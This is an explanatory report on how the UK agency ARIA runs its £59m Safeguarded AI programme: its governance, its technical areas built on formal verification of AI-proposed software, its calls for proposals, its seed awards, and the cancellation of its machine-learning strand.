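# How ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme solicits, selects and contracts the teams it funds

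## ARIA, the Safeguarded AI programme and who decides what

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds scientific research with a high risk of failure and a large possible benefit. Parliament created it through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 (the ARIA Act). The government formally established it by a commencement order in January 2023, with £800m in funding, according to Physics World's *UK creates ‘high-risk, high reward’ research funding agency*. ARIA is modelled on DARPA, the US defence research agency, but has no tie to the military. DARPA's predecessor, ARPA, played a crucial part in creating the early internet, according to *ARIA* (2023), UKTN's news report on the launch. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the statutory rules on public procurement and from the Freedom of Information Act 2000, according to the agency's website.

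Safeguarded AI is a £59m ARIA programme that began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA pays outside teams to build mathematical tools for proving that software and AI-controlled systems behave as they should, and to try those tools on real problems.

ARIA has few staff for the sums it handles. At 31 March 2026 it had 86 staff and 15 programmes, according to its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26* (2026). It spent £152.3m in the year to that date, up from £30.7m the year before and within the £183.9m limit approved by Parliament. Its active research agreements totalled £514.1m, well above its annual spending, because most projects last several years. In the 2025 Spending Review the government promised the agency at least £1bn more over the review period. Outside firms supply some of its labour. Two of the four people listed as the programme team on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page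 in June 2026 worked for a contractor, Pace.

ARIA's sponsor department changed in summer 2026. It had been the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and ARIA's annual report, which went to Parliament in mid-July, still names DSIT. On 22 July the government announced that it would share out DSIT's functions and rename the business department the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). That fact sheet does not mention ARIA, but ARIA's website now lists the renamed department as its sponsor. The same reshuffle moved AI strategy and the AI Security Institute, the government's body for testing advanced AI, to the Cabinet Office. Different ministers therefore oversee ARIA's work on AI safety and the government's own.

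### From ministers to Programme Directors

Ministers oversee ARIA mainly through funding and appointments, and do not choose projects. The Secretary of State appoints the chair and the non-executive members of the board, one of whom is the Government Chief Scientific Adviser. ARIA gives two accounts of how the chief executive is appointed in the same annual report. In one passage, it lists the post among the Secretary of State's appointments. In another, it explains that this applied only to the first chief executive, and that the chair now proposes a candidate after consulting the non-executive members. The Secretary of State must consent, and can refuse only in the interests of national security. The second account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and cites the Act.

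DSIT's *ARIA Framework Agreement* (2023) sets the terms between the agency and its sponsor, and sets out how they resolve disagreements. The two sides first try to settle the matter informally. If they fail, the civil servant responsible for ARIA's sponsorship runs a formal process, which can go up to the Director General for Science, Innovation and Growth and the department's chief accounting officer. The Director General, Alex Jones, attended three of the ARIA board's four regular meetings in 2025–26 as an observer. The agreement refers throughout to a department that the government has since broken up.

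ARIA's board agrees the annual plan and the agency's appetite for risk, and it challenges the chief executive. It hears about programmes, but the executives, who meet every two weeks, approve them. In 2025–26 ARIA added "programme selection and challenge" to its top strategic risks. It responded by recruiting a chief technology officer and revising the minimum standards a programme must meet for executive approval. The board's ethics committee reviews programmes and makes recommendations. According to ARIA's governance chart, the committee can advise and challenge but has no delegated power. As Accounting Officer, the chief executive is personally accountable to Parliament for the agency's money, and the Comptroller and Auditor General audits the accounts.

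Most decisions about the research itself belong to the Programme Director, the employee who designs a programme, runs its calls for bids and recommends which projects to fund. ARIA took this role from DARPA. A director typically serves three years, which can be extended by two. According to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026), the short term is meant to force directors to cut projects that are not working and put more into those that are. The Act supports this approach by letting ARIA give particular weight to the benefits of research "that carries a high risk of failure". Large decisions can also start at the Programme Director's level. In November 2025, ARIA dropped a third of the programme's original design. According to the Programme Director's account, published by ARIA (2025), the idea of stopping immediately came up in a conversation between him, his technical specialist and the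 chief technology officer.

An opportunity space is a broad field that ARIA considers important, underexplored and ready for a breakthrough. Within it, a Programme Director runs one or more programmes, each with a fixed goal and budget. ARIA also funds single ideas there through small awards of up to £500,000, called opportunity seeds. Each programme is divided into numbered Technical Areas (TAs), which have their own aims and calls for proposals. A call for proposals, or solicitation, is the published document that invites bids. ARIA calls anyone who wins funding a Creator, whether a person, a team or an organisation. Of the research funding that ARIA awarded in 2025–26, universities received 38.3 per cent by value, non-profits 28.5 per cent and companies 21.4 per cent.

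Safeguarded AI began in an opportunity space called Mathematics for Safe AI. By autumn 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed the programme under a different opportunity space, Trust Everything, Everywhere, which also includes a programme on secure dealings between AI agents.

### What the programme set out to build

ARIA's original plan, published in early 2024, had a technical half and a political half. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's revised programme thesis of May 2026, summarises both. ARIA would show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration would then help build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper", a process that checks what the AI produces before anyone relies on it.

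The checking relies on formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement in every case that a model of it allows. For example, a computer program might control the pump that fills a 100-litre water tank. Once a minute, the program reads the level and runs the pump for the next minute only if the level is at or below 80 litres. The pump adds at most 10 litres a minute, while users draw off an unknown amount. The requirement is that the tank never overflows.

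A tester could run this program for a month without seeing a spill and still not know what would happen under an untried pattern of demand, whereas a proof covers every pattern. Suppose the level is at or below 90 litres at some minute. If it is at or below 80, the pump may run, and a minute later the level is at most 80 + 10 = 90. If it is above 80, the pump stays off and the level cannot rise. Either way, the level is still at or below 90 a minute later, so a tank that starts at or below 90 never reaches 100.

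The description of the tank, pump and users is the world model, and the ban on overflowing is the safety specification. The certificate is the fact that the level never leaves the range up to 90. Such evidence may be hard to find but is easy to check. In the gatekeeper workflow, an AI system proposes both the program and the certificate, and a small, trusted checker accepts or rejects them, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program.

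People have to trust the model and the specification. If a faulty valve lets the pump deliver 25 litres a minute, a tank holding 80 litres goes to 105 and spills, even though the proof contains no error. The specification also doesn't require the program to keep the tank from running dry, so a program that never switched the pump on would pass. Ammann accepts that trust shifts to specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs, and she treats human review of them as a separate research problem. For physical systems, her thesis adds a monitor, which checks whether incoming readings still fit the model, and a backup controller.

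ARIA had far harder systems in mind than a tank, including electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials, which mix computer control, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A specification for such a system might put an upper limit on the probability of harm, compared with doing nothing. For a neural network that controls a power grid, a proof that a person could write out may not exist in any manageable form. One hope is to train a second network to act as the certificate and then verify it, which can take much less work than finding it.

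A DARPA programme called HACMS is a precedent for part of this. Its formally verified software, including a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real machines, one of them a manned helicopter. But Ammann concedes that the effort of proof has historically scaled poorly with the size of the system, and verifying seL4 did not require modelling a physical system such as a power grid or a hospital. HACMS is therefore better evidence for verified software than for the wider physical applications of the 2024 plan.

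### The Technical Areas and their two numberings

ARIA first divided the programme into three Technical Areas (TAs): scaffolding, machine learning and applications. As ARIA described it in 2025, TA1 would supply a language and platform for world models, specifications and proof certificates. TA2 would train AI systems to use that platform, and ARIA planned to spend £18m on it, about 30 per cent of the programme's budget, through one large award. TA3 would apply the results in particular industries.

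In late 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part, saying that frontier AI would soon supply many of the needed abilities, and moved the £18m to TA1. It then narrowed the applications part to cybersecurity and, in May 2026, renamed it TA2, the number the machine-learning part had used. Since then "TA2" has referred to either part, sometimes on the same ARIA web page.

| Part of the programme | Number from 2024 | Number since May 2026 | Unambiguous name |
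|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling (at first "Scaffolding") | TA1 | TA1 | TA1 |
| Machine learning | TA2 | None: ARIA cancelled it in 2025 | Original TA2 |
| Applications | TA3 | TA2 | TA3 for events before May 2026, new TA2 for events after |

TA1 kept its number and its four subdivisions. In TA1.1, Theory, mathematicians look for a single language to express the many kinds of model engineers already use, from differential equations to models of random processes. They hope to build it on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together. Ammann compares the most ambitious version to the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the SQL database language and its ecosystem. TA1.2, Infrastructure, covers systems for storing and checking proofs when large numbers of AI agents work on them at once. One idea is a database that stores a theorem only after verifying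 its proof.

TA1.3 covers how a small team of people can write, question and audit specifications when AI agents work much faster than they can. TA1.4 covers social and legal questions that no proof can settle. Someone has to choose the acceptable level of risk in a specification, and the people affected may disagree. In 2025 ARIA was funding six teams on TA1.4, with backgrounds ranging from economics and law to practical philosophy.

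In the revised thesis, verifying physical systems remains a goal, but one to reach once the tools mature. Societal resilience, starting with secure software, replaces the hope of an early international agreement on gatekeepers. By May 2026 ARIA had committed all of TA1's money, and the funds still open to bidders were in the new TA2.

### The people in charge

David Dalrymple, who goes by "davidad", designed the programme and directed it for almost three years. He is a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter, and he had spent years on the idea that mathematics could make AI trustworthy. Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist from the start, had earlier founded a research organisation, now called Principles of Intelligence, that brought physicists and neuroscientists into AI safety. In the spring of 2026 she took over as Programme Director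 and Dalrymple became Technical Advisor. ARIA presents such handovers as a strength of fixed terms. A handover was likely here anyway, because the programme runs for about three and a half years and a director's normal term is three.

Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, joined as Scientific Director in August 2024. In summer 2025, ARIA was still offering late applicants to the original TA2 a meeting with a team that included an unnamed "Scientific Director". The June 2026 team list includes neither Bengio nor the title, so he has probably left the role.

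ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, specialises in formal methods and cybersecurity, and created HACMS during an earlier spell at DARPA. She succeeded ARIA's founding head, Ilan Gur, in February 2026, after ARIA had dropped the original TA2 and about three months before it published the thesis that made cybersecurity the first application.

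## How the programme was divided into separate calls

An ARIA programme is based on a thesis, a published argument for what a field could achieve and how. Teams cannot bid on the thesis itself, so ARIA issues a call for proposals for each part of it. Each call briefly restates the argument and sets the aims, funding, dates and criteria for that part. ARIA issued six calls for Safeguarded AI between April 2024 and June 2025, and two more, both for cybersecurity, in 2026.

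| Call | Opened | Closed | Money | Awards expected | Project length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TA1.1 Theory, Phase 1 | 11 April 2024 | 28 May 2024 | Up to £3.5m | 10–16 | To September 2025 |
| TA3 Applications, Phase 1 | 7 August 2024 | 2 October 2024 | £5.4m | About 10 | 12–15 months, to March 2026 at the latest |
| TA1.4 Sociotechnical Integration, Phase 1 | 15 October 2024 | 2 January 2025 | £3.4m | 2–6 | Up to 18 months |
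| TA1.2 Backend and TA1.3 Human-Computer Interface | 11 February 2025 | 9 April 2025 | £14.2m | 3–6 across both | 27 months (TA1.2), 30 months (TA1.3) |
| Original TA2, Phase 1 | 2 April 2025 | 30 April 2025 | £1m | Up to 5 | 3.5 months |
| Original TA2, Phase 2 (later cancelled) | 25 June 2025 | 1 October 2025 | £18m | 1 | Early 2026 to end of 2027 |
| New TA2, first cybersecurity call | 2026, date not listed | 2026, date not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed |
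| New TA2, rolling cybersecurity call | 4 September 2026 | Rolling, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026 | Not listed | "A small number" | Eight-week sprints, total not listed |

The table has gaps because ARIA's list of calls gives no dates or budget for the first cybersecurity call. The dates of the rolling call appear in Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA: Safeguarded AI - Cybersecurity* (2026), a notice on a site that advertises research funding.

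The six calls of 2024 and 2025 offered a total of £45.5m. The second phases that ARIA had planned for TA1.1, TA1.4 and TA3 bring this to nearly £57m, out of a programme budget of £59m. By mid-2025, almost all the money had a planned use, so ARIA could fund a substantial new idea only by diverting money from its existing plans.

### Why ARIA split the work, and why theory came first

The parts of the programme needed different people working under different rules, which would have been hard to combine in one call. ARIA wanted everything produced in TA1 to be open, because it hoped the tools would become a shared platform that rival companies and governments could trust. In the TA3 call, it let teams keep ownership of their domain models and control systems. For the original TA2, it wanted a secure site that would not leak model weights, and it barred both for-profit companies and universities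 from hosting the work directly.

ARIA also wanted different numbers of winners, with many small teams exploring theory in parallel and one organisation working on machine learning. In April 2024 the social questions formed the fourth strand of the machine-learning part, TA2.4. By August, a revision of the thesis proposed several academic groups doing open-access work, "more like TA1.1 than like the single effort of TA2", and ARIA renumbered the strand TA1.4. Because of this change, the social research had its own money and teams when ARIA cancelled the original TA2 the following year.

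ARIA funded theory first because most of the programme's thesis depended on whether that work succeeded. If mathematicians could not find a common language for models and proofs, nobody would need software to store them or AI to write them. ARIA could test this with £3.5m before committing larger sums.

The applications call (TA3) came next, ahead of the software call, because ARIA wanted to learn what operators of power grids or clinical trials needed before other teams built tools for them. The TA3 teams would write a series of test problems, from simple to complex, on which the theorists could try out their ideas. These problems would also serve as benchmarks for the whole programme.

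In practice the stages overlapped. ARIA opened the £14.2m software call in February 2025, a month before it planned to decide whether to fund a second phase of theory. It then opened the first call for the original TA2 a week before the software bids closed. ARIA had little choice, because the programme ends in late 2027 and waiting for a finished theory would have left little more than a year to build anything with it. The TA3 call, planned for May 2024, and the software call, planned for later that year, had both come out late. But overlapping the stages lost part of the benefit of running them in order, since ARIA had to start paying for some work before it knew whether the theory that work depended on was sound.

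### TA1.1: many small problems, one eventual language

ARIA wanted TA1.1 to end in a single document, a dissertation-length definition of the languages in which people and AI systems would write world models, specifications and proof certificates. Each team would work on one "plausibly critical" problem, meaning one whose solution might well be part of the best way to develop those languages. Bidders did not have to know what the other steps would be, and ARIA did not want any of them to attempt the full document yet.

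ARIA wanted the language to join up engineers' existing kinds of model and to combine three kinds of uncertainty. In the water tank example from the previous section, the uncertainty is probabilistic if the designer knows how likely each level of demand is. It is nondeterministic if she knows only that demand will lie between 0 and 15 litres a minute and has no grounds for thinking one value more likely than another. The third kind is partiality, which means that the model gives no answer for some inputs, perhaps because a calculation never finishes or because two assumptions contradict each other.

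ARIA suggested credal sets, which are convex sets of probability distributions, as a baseline for combining probability with nondeterminism. Suppose the designer knows only that the chance of heavy demand on a given day is between 20 and 40 per cent, and the tank runs dry on 2 per cent of heavy-demand days and never on others. The daily chance of running dry is then between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent. A guarantee has to hold for every distribution in the set, so the designer can promise only that the chance is at most 0.8 per cent.

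Two further requirements concerned practical use. A small change to a model should need only a small change to its proof, because a system that required a new proof after every edit would be impractical to maintain. The language should also be able to handle a neural network of 100 million parameters while exposing the network's internal structure to analysis.

Bids could be up to four pages long. ARIA's guidance for applicants, *Safeguarded AI Programme TA1.1 Call* (2024), required them to list the known technical risks and show what they would achieve in three, six and twelve months. They also had to explain what they would work on if ARIA turned them down, which helps a funder judge whether its money would change anything. Applicants had to give formal criteria for the problem. In its answers to bidders' questions, ARIA said this meant stating the theorems a team hoped to prove, as if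 they were the main result of a paper. It advised giving about equal space to those criteria, one or two new ideas, and the weaknesses of alternative approaches. An ideal answer might set out three variants of an idea, rule out one and leave the other two open.

ARIA did not want proposals that claimed to meet every objective. Software was out of scope unless it supported the mathematics, such as a rough prototype or a development inside a proof assistant (a program that checks each step of a proof). ARIA was unlikely to fund approaches that fit poorly with probability or causal modelling, and it discouraged joint bids from institutions whose staff would not work together about once a week.

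The call was written for mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists, although anyone could apply, including individuals and large companies. ARIA offered to pay for more than 80 per cent of a senior academic's time, or to let an early-career researcher lead. It also invited people who make teaching videos and tutorials to explain the more obscure mathematics to engineers. With 10 to 16 awards, the average was between about £220,000 and £350,000, enough to fund a small group for a year.

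When many teams work on parts of one problem, each can succeed and the results may still not fit together. ARIA expected Creators to meet every quarter and adjust their work to one another's. It also planned a confidential survey, twice a year, in which Creators would rate how much they used and helped each other's work. ARIA said the aim was to approximate each team's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that credits each member of a group with the average amount they add across every order in which the group could form. Suppose team A's result is worth 2 alone, team B's is worth nothing alone, and together they are worth 6. If A arrives first, it adds 2 and B adds 4. If B arrives first, it adds nothing and A adds 6. The averages are 4 for A and 2 for B, so B gets credit even though its work is useful only when combined with A's. A survey of colleagues can estimate this only roughly,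 but it rewards the collaboration ARIA needed.

ARIA planned to join up the work in a second phase, from September 2025 to September 2026, with an estimated £1.9m. It would choose one Creator as lead author of the language definition, and expected the right person to stand out during the first year. It also said newcomers could bid for this phase. ARIA's list of calls shows no competition for it, so ARIA may have continued with teams it already funded.

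### TA1.4: who decides what counts as safe

In its October 2024 call for TA1.4, ARIA looked for economists, lawyers, political scientists and other social researchers. It asked for ways to help the people affected by a specification deliberate about acceptable risk, and for mathematical bargaining methods to use when deliberation fails.

ARIA also wanted to know how a society could draw a societal risk curve for AI. Nuclear and aviation regulators use these curves to set limits on accidents of different sizes. A curve plots the number of deaths against how often accidents at least that deadly may occur. A regulator might, for example, tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people once in a thousand years, but one that kills a thousand or more only once in a million years.

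Other suggested topics had less to do with the mathematics. One was how to make an organisation that builds powerful AI weigh risks to outsiders when it decides what to release. Another was how to share the gains if the technology automated valuable work, and ARIA gave the example of insurance against job losses in a particular occupation. ARIA accepted solutions that involved no AI.

Bidders again had four pages. ARIA excluded studies of the technology's effects on society because the technology did not exist yet. It reserved £1m for those studies and expected to invite bids around late 2026. That call had not appeared on ARIA's list by autumn 2026. In May, Ammann had described TA1 as fully funded, so it is unclear whether the £1m is still set aside.

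Success in TA1.4 meant influencing how others designed and used the system. ARIA gave examples of how four kinds of output might be used. Algorithms could go into the software built by TA1.2 and TA1.3, and philosophical or strategic insights could inform decisions generally. The other two examples involved the original TA2. Mathematical theories would give its machine-learning teams something to train against, and the organisation that ARIA planned to fund could add decision-making procedures to its bylaws. TA1.4 teams could also offer to probe that organisation's governance for weaknesses. ARIA funded six teams, the most it had expected, and planned for them to start in March 2025. About eight months later, it cancelled the part of the programme that would have funded the organisation.

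### TA1.2 and TA1.3: software for an unfinished language

In its February 2025 call, ARIA shifted its focus from researchers to software companies. The companies would build TA1.2's storage and proof-checking system, then called the "backend", and TA1.3's tools for writing and questioning specifications. ARIA mainly wanted software development organisations with a record of bespoke work and strengths in mathematics for TA1.2 or design for TA1.3. The £14.2m budget was for three to six awards, which would average about £2.4m to £4.7m each, roughly ten times the size of a theory award.

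After the award, the TA1.2 teams would first write a detailed requirements document with the mathematicians of TA1.1. ARIA's call only outlined the requirements, which included version control for mathematical models, strong encryption and the ability to check several existing proof formats and any new ones that TA1.1 invented. The call neither asked for nor ruled out a complete technical design, but a bidder could hardly have supplied one because the language that the software had to implement did not exist. Bidders submitted four pages for one area or seven for both, with a staffing plan and draft milestones for each of nine or ten quarters.

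This favoured companies that were good at finding out what users need. ARIA listed close contact with other Creators and quick cycles of design and testing among the qualities it expected to predict success. It would measure success in TA1.3 by user reviews from across the programme. It did not expect any one applicant to have all the skills, and accepted that some winners would hire staff after the award.

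ARIA would not fund general software development, products that wrap an existing language model for a single industry, or AI safety work without formal, quantitative guarantees. These exclusions ruled out bids that matched the topic but not the programme's purpose, a problem for any funder of a fashionable subject.

The projects would run for 27 or 30 months, with a go/no-go decision after 12. ARIA would judge the TA1.2 teams on how well they had gathered and defined the requirements, and the TA1.3 teams on a small set of interfaces they had designed and tested. Work was due to start in early June 2025, so the decision would come around June 2026, three months before the language definition was due. ARIA would therefore have to decide whether to pay for another 15 months of TA1.2 work before there was a final definition of what the teams were to build.

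### The planned handovers and the missing organisation

ARIA published a timetable linking the parts of the programme in its April 2025 call for the original TA2. The machine-learning organisation would sign off the first requirements of TA1.2 and TA1.3 in May 2026, and ARIA would narrow TA3 to between two and four application areas in July. In September, TA1.1 would give the full language specification to the software teams, who would have about a year to implement it. The machine-learning organisation would take over maintenance of the code in August or September 2027, and the TA3 teams would deliver products or real pilots by the end of 2027.

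The organisation was therefore to be first a customer for the software and later its caretaker. ARIA cancelled the original TA2 in November 2025, six months before the first of these dates, which left nobody to fill either role. The TA1.2 teams lost one of the two groups whose requirements were meant to define success. The teams had also expected to build an interface through which the organisation's AI could submit claims about a neural controller and receive a counterexample to learn from if a check failed.

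Separate calls limited the damage because the theory, software and social projects did not legally depend on the £18m award, which ARIA had not yet made. If one consortium had held the whole programme under a single agreement, ARIA would have had to renegotiate all of it. The technical gap was also smaller than it appears from the timetable. In Ammann's revised design, general-purpose AI agents from outside the programme do the work once meant for specially trained models, so the backend still has AI agents using it.

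Those agents cannot sign off a requirements document or take responsibility for a body of code. Ammann lists the maintenance and governance of the open-source tools after the programme among her unanswered questions, and names no successor to the organisation that ARIA had planned. The main weakness of dividing a programme this way seems to be that the parts still depend on each other. ARIA can drop one part without financial or contractual complications, but the other teams won their awards on the assumption that it would exist, so someone has to search their plans for every place where it was needed.

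It is unclear whether TA1.1 handed over its specification in September 2026. In May, Ammann still described the reference definition as something the programme aimed to deliver, and gave no date. She also presented the backend's main features as "current thinking", though its requirements had been due for sign-off that month. The autumn 2026 version of ARIA's programme page does not mention a handover. That omission is weak evidence of a delay, since one funded team can pass a document to another without announcing it. But ARIA meant the definition to be an open reference for the rest of the programme, so a finished version should be published soon. If it is late, the software teams lose part of the year they had to implement it, because the programme's end date has not moved.

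## Small first awards before large ones

ARIA paid the TA1.2 and TA1.3 teams to start building software for a language whose definition was unfinished. Elsewhere it made small awards first to find out whether larger ones made sense. These funded single ideas outside the programme, studies of what potential customers needed, and plans for a new research organisation. In each case ARIA could stop after the small award. The value of being able to stop depends on what ARIA can learn from the small award and how much it costs compared with the one that might follow.

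### Opportunity seeds: one idea, outside the programme

Programme Directors award both programme funding and opportunity seeds. A programme has a total budget of £10m to £100m, according to ARIA's *Funding* page, and its projects serve a common goal, while an opportunity seed stands alone and only has to fit the wider opportunity space.

ARIA ran a seed competition in Mathematics for Safe AI, Safeguarded AI's original opportunity space, in January and February 2025. *Opportunity Seeds* (2025), the call for that round, offered between £10,000 and £500,000 for up to two years. Seed applicants skipped the concept paper, a short outline that comes before the full proposal in some ARIA competitions. They wrote up to three pages on what they wanted to do, why it mattered, why nobody had done it, how they would do it and why they were the right people. ARIA hoped the writing would take two or three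 hours. It planned to draw up a shortlist 16 days after the deadline, invite those applicants to meet the Programme Director, and decide eight days later.

ARIA excluded commercial products, ideas that belonged in the programme's own calls, and anything likely to happen without its money. One of its criteria was whether promising early results would make it want to "double down on the bet with additional funding". It also invited criticism of the assumptions behind Safeguarded AI, because such criticism costs little compared with the £59m the director is spending on a contested thesis.

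ARIA expected to make about 10 awards and made 15, all of which ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* page still marks as active:

| Seed project | Lead |
|---|---|
| Formalising and mitigating the "eliciting latent knowledge" problem | Francis Rhys Ward |
| End-to-end verification for constraint programming | Ciaran McCreesh |
| SFBench | Jason Gross, Theorem and Redwood Research |
| Hardware-level AI safety verification | Edoardo Manino, Manchester; Mirco Giacobbe, Birmingham |
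| Dovetail Research | Alfred Harwood, Dovetail Research |
| FV-Spec, a benchmark for formal verification of software | Mike Dodds and Ledah Casburn, Galois |
| Human Inductive Bias Project | Chris Pang, Meridian |
| Feasibility of using language models to produce large logic-based expert systems | Joar Skalse |
| Singular learning theory for safe AI agents | Daniel Murfet, Timaeus |
| Learning-theoretic AI alignment research agenda | Vanessa Kosoy, CORAL |
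| Combining physical and intentional stance for safe AI | Martin Biehl, Cross Labs; Manuel Baltieri, Araya; Nathaniel Virgo, Hertfordshire |
| SafePlanBench and logically constrained reinforcement learning | Agustín Martinez Suñé, Oxford |
| GFlowNet-steered probabilistic program synthesis | Sam Staton, Nikolay Malkin and Younesse Kaddar, Oxford |
| SCRY-AI, automated risk calculations | Vehbi Deger Turan, Metaculus |
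| Extraction of structured knowledge from language for scientific discovery | Nikolay Malkin and Henry Gouk, Edinburgh |

The list doesn't give award amounts, but based on the limits in the call, the 15 awards cost between £150,000 and £7.5m in total. ARIA expected most awards to be below the maximum for a single award. No project title is plainly a critique of the programme. Skalse's project comes closest, because the programme assumes that AI can help people write large formal models.

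Three of the winners, Kosoy, Staton and Giacobbe, also appear on ARIA's list of TA1.1 Creators. ARIA's rules allow this if the projects differ. ARIA already funded these three, so it learned more from their seed awards about the ideas than about the people.

The seeds also let ARIA fund work that the programme had ruled out. ARIA turned away proposals on verified software in its TA3 call of August 2024, saying that AI researchers already considered the field possible and valuable, but it promised a separate call for them. Five months later ARIA invited work on verified software and secure hardware in its seed call, and several of the winning projects are in or near those fields. When secure software became the programme's main application in 2026, ARIA had been paying specialists in the subject for about a year. ARIA attributes the change to the progress of frontier AI, and there is no sign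 that the specialists' results caused it.

A Programme Director may invite a seed team with a compelling result to apply for more funding, but ARIA doesn't promise a second award. A seed project may also grow into a larger project or inspire a new programme. In its answers to applicants' questions, ARIA (2024) says it expects many seed projects to show that an approach isn't feasible, and it counts this as an excellent result if the idea was good and the method sound. ARIA supervises seed projects lightly, promising a meeting at least once a quarter.

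This means a seed takes few resources to run, but much of what ARIA learns depends on the people who attend those meetings. Dalrymple ran the space when ARIA chose the 15 and moved to an advisory role in spring 2026, when a two-year project would have had about a year left. Ammann had worked beside him throughout, which probably limited the loss of knowledge.

In March 2026 ARIA added the space to a rolling call, so applicants no longer have to wait for a new round. *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) describes the call as an experiment across four opportunity spaces, again with up to £500,000 per project. ARIA has since moved Safeguarded AI to the Trust Everything, Everywhere space, but it still lists the 15 seeds under Mathematics for Safe AI.

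### TA3 Phase 1: finding out what customers need

In the applications part of the programme, ARIA planned to fund about 10 small projects in Phase 1 and then choose a few for much larger awards in Phase 2. The Phase 1 budget was £5.4m, or about £540,000 per team. ARIA's August 2024 call gives the Phase 2 budget as £8.4m in one place and £8.2m in another. Two to four teams would share it, each working full-time on a different application, for an average of about £2m to £4.2m per team.

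ARIA wanted application areas where the science was settled and the difficulty came from having many interacting parts. Outcomes had to be predictable in principle, so that a small error in the starting data wouldn't ruin the forecast. Each area also had to have an existing method to compare against, a strong need for trust, and potential value in the billions of pounds. ARIA's list of possibilities included railway signals, wastewater and weather prediction, even though weather forecasts are very sensitive to small errors in the starting data. ARIA evidently hadn't applied its tests strictly when it drew up the list, and left much of the sorting until the bids and pilots.

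Applicants chose between two tracks. Track 1 was for product developers, who would study an industry's needs and prepare to build something for it. Track 2 was for organisations that might use the product, such as network operators. These organisations would supply data, describe how they currently worked and comment on the developers' output. An operator that wanted to build its own solution with a small in-house team belonged in Track 1.

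By the end, a Track 1 team had to produce its share of the programme's test problems, a list of requirements, data or a simulator, and tests for judging any future AI controller. It also had to show a believable route to deployment. ARIA asked for a licence to use the teams' data in research elsewhere in the programme. Companies could mark sensitive details as "specification information", which could not leave the programme without their permission.

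Paying the customer makes sense when the people with useful knowledge are busy and gain nothing by sharing it. But it makes the customer's participation weaker evidence of demand. An operator that accepts a grant to answer a developer's questions shows it will take part in research, which is much easier than paying for the product or trusting it with a live system.

The start-up HASH ran one of the supply-chain projects. Its platform turns scattered company data into a single map of facts and processes. According to ARIA's programme page, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes the interviewees described, and identified the most promising uses for the programme's methods.

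HASH found that company data were often messy and incomplete, and that they left out the decisions that determine how a supply chain behaves. In ARIA's *HASH* (2026), an interview with the firm's two leaders, chief executive Dei Vilkinsons explains that a process that looks like 10 steps may turn out to have 50, with 20 branches and several procedures for escalating a problem. Much of this is known only to experienced staff. HASH also found that people on different teams used words such as "model" and "specification" to mean quite different things, and that the difference took a while to notice.

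These findings matter to the programme because it relies on proofs about models. If an engineer writes a model from the 10-step chart, a proof about it can be correct and still fail to cover a shortage that starts in one of the missing branches. The faulty valve in the water tank example caused the same kind of failure. Interviews are a cheap way to find such gaps before anyone spends millions on verification. HASH also works on the programme's user interface, so it can apply the lessons there.

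Both accounts of HASH's work are promotional, though. They report how many people the team interviewed and what it built, but not how well the models predict real supply chains or what a pilot has saved. In June 2026 HASH was running pilots and hoped to move into chemicals, defence and food production over the following year.

Phase 1 was an expensive way to choose winners. It took about 39 per cent of the money planned for the two phases combined, and most of its teams would not have advanced to Phase 2. The cost is easier to justify if the results were useful in themselves, as ARIA intended, because the theorists and software teams needed the test problems regardless of which applicants advanced.

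ARIA also left the second phase open to newcomers. The notice on the government's grants website describes successful Phase 1 teams advancing to Phase 2 but doesn't mention new entrants, so a company relying on it might have thought the first phase was the only way to join. ARIA dropped the Phase 2 call when it turned to cybersecurity, so nobody entered by either route. ARIA let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

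### The original TA2: paying teams to write a bid

For the machine-learning part, ARIA planned to give £18m to one organisation that might not exist yet. It began, at almost no cost, with *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, which invited possible founders, partners and advisers to fill in a short form and offered to introduce suitable people to one another.

ARIA then set aside £1m for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full bids. Five winners would receive an average of £200,000 each for the work of one or two people, or about £29,000 to £57,000 per person per month, which is far more than most salaries. Part of the difference could go on legal, accounting and regulatory advice for setting up the organisation, which ARIA does not normally pay for. Each team could also have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with Dalrymple and Bengio.

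ARIA has disclosed little about who won. Its June 2025 call for Phase 2 refers to "a handful of teams" without naming them, and its archived entry for the competition gives only the maximum of five.

ARIA asked for Phase 2 bids of 30 to 50 pages. It allowed up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine questions about the organisation. The summary and team description also counted towards the limit, so a bidder could not use both allowances in full. The organisational questions covered how to choose and replace board members, how to make the non-profit status as close to permanent as possible, and how to stop inventions passing to a company with other aims.

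The host had to be a non-profit based in the UK. ARIA barred for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. Either could still create an affiliated non-profit and share its brand, staff or money with it, if the new body had a separate board and legal structure. ARIA gave the Francis Crick Institute and the Alan Turing Institute as examples of the kind of body a university might help set up.

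Bidders also needed other funders to promise at least £3.6m, a fifth of ARIA's contribution, payable only if ARIA made the award. ARIA is usually willing to pay a project's full cost without matched funding. It made an exception here, partly because it wanted the organisation to become independent and outlast the programme. In August 2024, ARIA expected the organisation to secure outside money at some point before the programme ended (ARIA, 2024). By April 2025, it wanted teams to have the commitments when they applied.

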